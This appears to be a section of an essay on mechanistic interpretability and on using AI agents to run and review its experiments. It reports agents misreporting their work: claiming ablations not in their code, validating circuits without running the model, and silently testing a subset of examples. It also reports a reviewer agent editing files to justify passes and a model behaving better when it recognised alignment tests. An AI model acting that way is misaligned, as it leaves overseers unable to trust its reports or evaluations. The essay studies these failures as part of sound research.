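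The score of 0.99 probably overstates how well coactivation would work in a language model. In toy networks of this kind, inputs typically switch on rarely and independently, so pieces that handle the same input switch on together. In a language model, pieces with different functions may also switch on together, because some topics often occur in the same text.

### The same question in a language model

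Mayner also planned a test on the 67-million-parameter language model that VPD had split into pieces. The plan required the text for choosing settings and the text for the final test to come from different documents. But the text came with no record of which document each passage belonged to, so Mayner reported no verdict. Mayner then wrote a new plan that separated the text by passage and committed to it before computing any test results.

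Nobody knows this model's true mechanisms, so the new score instead measured how much the model's predictions changed when it ran with only some of the groups. Coactivation's groups changed the predictions least. Groups from K-FAC, Fisher cosine and a further measure called tangent-field all changed them more, by margins well outside the statistical uncertainty.

Mayner also tested particular behaviours, such as the model completing "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to" with "her". Removing the groups that coactivation linked to this behaviour made "her" about 1.5 million times less likely, compared with only about six times for K-FAC's groups. When Mayner switched everything off and then turned only the selected groups back on, coactivation's groups restored nearly all of the behaviour and K-FAC's restored almost none.

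However, removing coactivation's groups also disturbed unrelated text much more. They may contain pieces that the model needs for almost everything, which would make them look necessary for "her" as well. Comparing groups with the same number of pieces would help rule this out. The pronoun test had only 16 prompts per run, and another planned test gave no result because coactivation's groups produced none of the 256 matched pairs it needed. So coactivation is the best of these measures for this model, but it is less clear that its groups are separate mechanisms.

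### Silico

Mayner's page is on Goodfire's sharing site, but its account of the results doesn't credit an agent, so the page is best read as an example of a test that agents could run, not as evidence that they ran it.

Goodfire sells an agent for work like this, called Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes it as an agent that "plans and runs experiments, returns results, and learns over time". Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, says in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Thinking in Silico* that it began as an internal tool. A subscription costs $1,000 a month and covers roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Goodfire's researchers wrote its skills and prompts by hand, and users can share a project for others to copy and build on.

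Balsam wants users to feel like a professor managing a hundred graduate students. But such a professor would spend nearly all their time reading results, some of which would be wrong. Balsam says a coding agent can be brilliant and still miss a detail that invalidates the outcome.

### Checking the agents' work

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting agents' experiments, rather than getting agents to run them. Tan's team had seen agents report ablation studies that did not appear in the agents' code. One agent "validated" a circuit by checking that its parts were on a list, without running the model.

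The team built a second agent, MechEvalAgent, to review such work by rerunning it. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, whether a fresh run gives the same numbers, and whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 by agents and 10 by people. Human experts using the same checklists found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those, plus 51 that the experts missed.

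In one project, a research agent scored its circuit at 0.66, but MechEvalAgent scored the same circuit at 0.72. The research agent had tested only the first 20 examples without saying so. In another project, a circuit was described as strongly supported even though it retained −4.2% of the model's performance, meaning it leaned slightly towards the wrong answer. People caught some problems that MechEvalAgent missed, such as a figure reported for a whole task that came only from the translation part.

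If every reported failure is real, the experts and MechEvalAgent found 138 between them. The experts found 87 (63%) and MechEvalAgent found 118 (86%), with 67 found by both. If they searched independently, the expected total is 118 × 87/67, or about 153, so both missed about 15. They probably missed more, because they worked from the same checklists and so were likely to overlook the same failures.

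The comparison somewhat favours MechEvalAgent. It ran three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it, while only one expert reviewed each project. The experts were also co-authors of the study. Still, being able to run the code clearly helped, since MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time and versions that couldn't run code agreed only about 45% of the time. MechEvalAgent was also faster, usually taking under half an hour for an agent's project, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

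In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was reviewing to justify a pass. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files, but Tan acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate an evaluator like this. Its checks also don't cover the choice of unit, so a careful study could pass all of them even if it divided the network into the wrong parts.

### Screening a thousand candidates

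Agents can test far more candidate units than people can, but if few of the candidates are sound, false positives can outnumber true ones, as in medical screening. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 candidates are sound, and that a test passes 80% of the sound ones and 5% of the others. Then 40 sound candidates and about 48 unsound ones would pass.

| | Sound | Unsound | Share that are sound |
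|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Pass one test | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Pass two independent tests | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |

More than half of the candidates that pass one test are false successes. A second test removes most of these, but the two tests together also reject 18 of the 50 sound candidates. At 2.2 hours per candidate, the second test cuts the time needed to review everything that passed from about 190 hours to 76.

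The 93% figure holds only if the tests are independent. If half of the unsound candidates that passed the first test did so because of a flaw the second test shares, they will pass again, and only 56% of the candidates that pass both tests will be sound. Rerunning a test with new random seeds guards against lucky passes but not flaws the tests share. For example, a test that checks only whether SAE features look clear would pass even features from a network with random weights, on every layer and every seed. A better second test would compare the results with those from an untrained network.

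At five to ten experiments a week, agents on a single Silico subscription would take two to four years to test each of the 1,000 candidates once, so people still have to decide which ones to test.

### Faithful or useful?

Before running any of these tests, people have to decide what makes a unit good. One standard is fidelity, which means that descriptions using the unit reproduce what the network does. An SAE's reconstruction error and Mayner's score for the language model both measure fidelity.

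Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for usefulness instead. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe spending much of 2024 looking for SAEs with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They learned little from this because they couldn't say what a lower but still non-zero error meant. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

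Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in a set of alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition from the model's activations, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts rather than from SAEs. This counts against using SAEs to choose directions, but the unit that solved the problem was still a direction.

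Success on a practical task often doesn't show which unit is better. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam describes asking models whether someone who has had four drinks should drive because everyone else has had eight. Models consistently said yes. A Goodfire researcher traced the mistake to one neuron that tracked the number of drinks too weakly, and strengthening it corrected the answer. Goodfire has also used parameter components to make a language model forget German but keep Dutch. Both units worked, but on different problems. A fairer comparison would give several agents the same fault, allow each agent only one kind of unit, and measure how well each repair works and how much else it disturbs.

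In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes another way to judge an explanation's usefulness, by whether it helps an expert notice a mistake and whether the resulting correction works. For example, a doctor might learn that a model suggested iron deficiency because the condition is common in the patient's age group, and know why this patient is an exception. This standard would favour units that people can understand, which a test of fidelity doesn't require.

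Judging by usefulness has its own risks. Nanda and the other DeepMind researchers warn that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now" but still miss strategic deception. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't look inside the model, so work survives by beating those methods rather than by producing understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* wrote that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

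The DeepMind team recommends exploring freely for about two weeks at most, then validating any insight on a practical task. Parameter decomposition would have struggled to follow that rule, since its developers spent 16 months on toy models before they published results on a language model. The rule might also have saved the field a lot of work on SAEs. Usefulness seems better for deciding which units deserve more effort, but fidelity is a better test of whether a unit describes the network at all.

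### What people and agents could both miss

Agents that test someone else's unit may miss whatever its definition excludes. All ten of Mayner's measures sorted the same pieces into groups, and each piece could belong to only one group. If a network uses one piece in two mechanisms, none of the ten groupings could represent that, and the score couldn't reward it. Testing more networks in the same way would leave the same gap. People can reduce this risk by including a rival unit with a different definition and asking agents to report what each unit leaves unexplained.

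People may also notice fewer anomalies when they no longer examine results themselves. Olah and colleagues came across the cat-and-car neuron because they were looking at neurons themselves. Someone who manages a hundred agents mostly reads their summaries, which often leave out odd results. Silico lets users open the code and data behind a result, but they have little reason to if the summary looks tidy.

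Reading a random sample of the logs would help. If an oddity appears in 10 of 1,000 logs, someone who reads 100 of them at random has about a 65% chance of seeing it, though they might not recognise that it matters. Delegating work to agents doesn't have to make people less attentive. Cammarata used agents to return to an anomaly that had been familiar for years.

The third worry is that people propose units slowly, which limits how much faster testing can help. By this history's count, people have proposed seven new units since March 2020, or about one a year. Suppose it takes a year to think of a unit and another year to test it. If agents cut testing to a week, the whole process would still take just over a year, so progress wouldn't quite double.

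That calculation assumes that faster testing doesn't help people think of new units, but it probably does, because they can drop bad ideas sooner and try stranger ones. Balsam says that one member of Goodfire's team invented a new featurizer, a tool for extracting features from a network, during a one-day hackathon built around long autonomous experiments. The featurizer could be a new way to find a familiar unit, or it could extract a new kind of unit.
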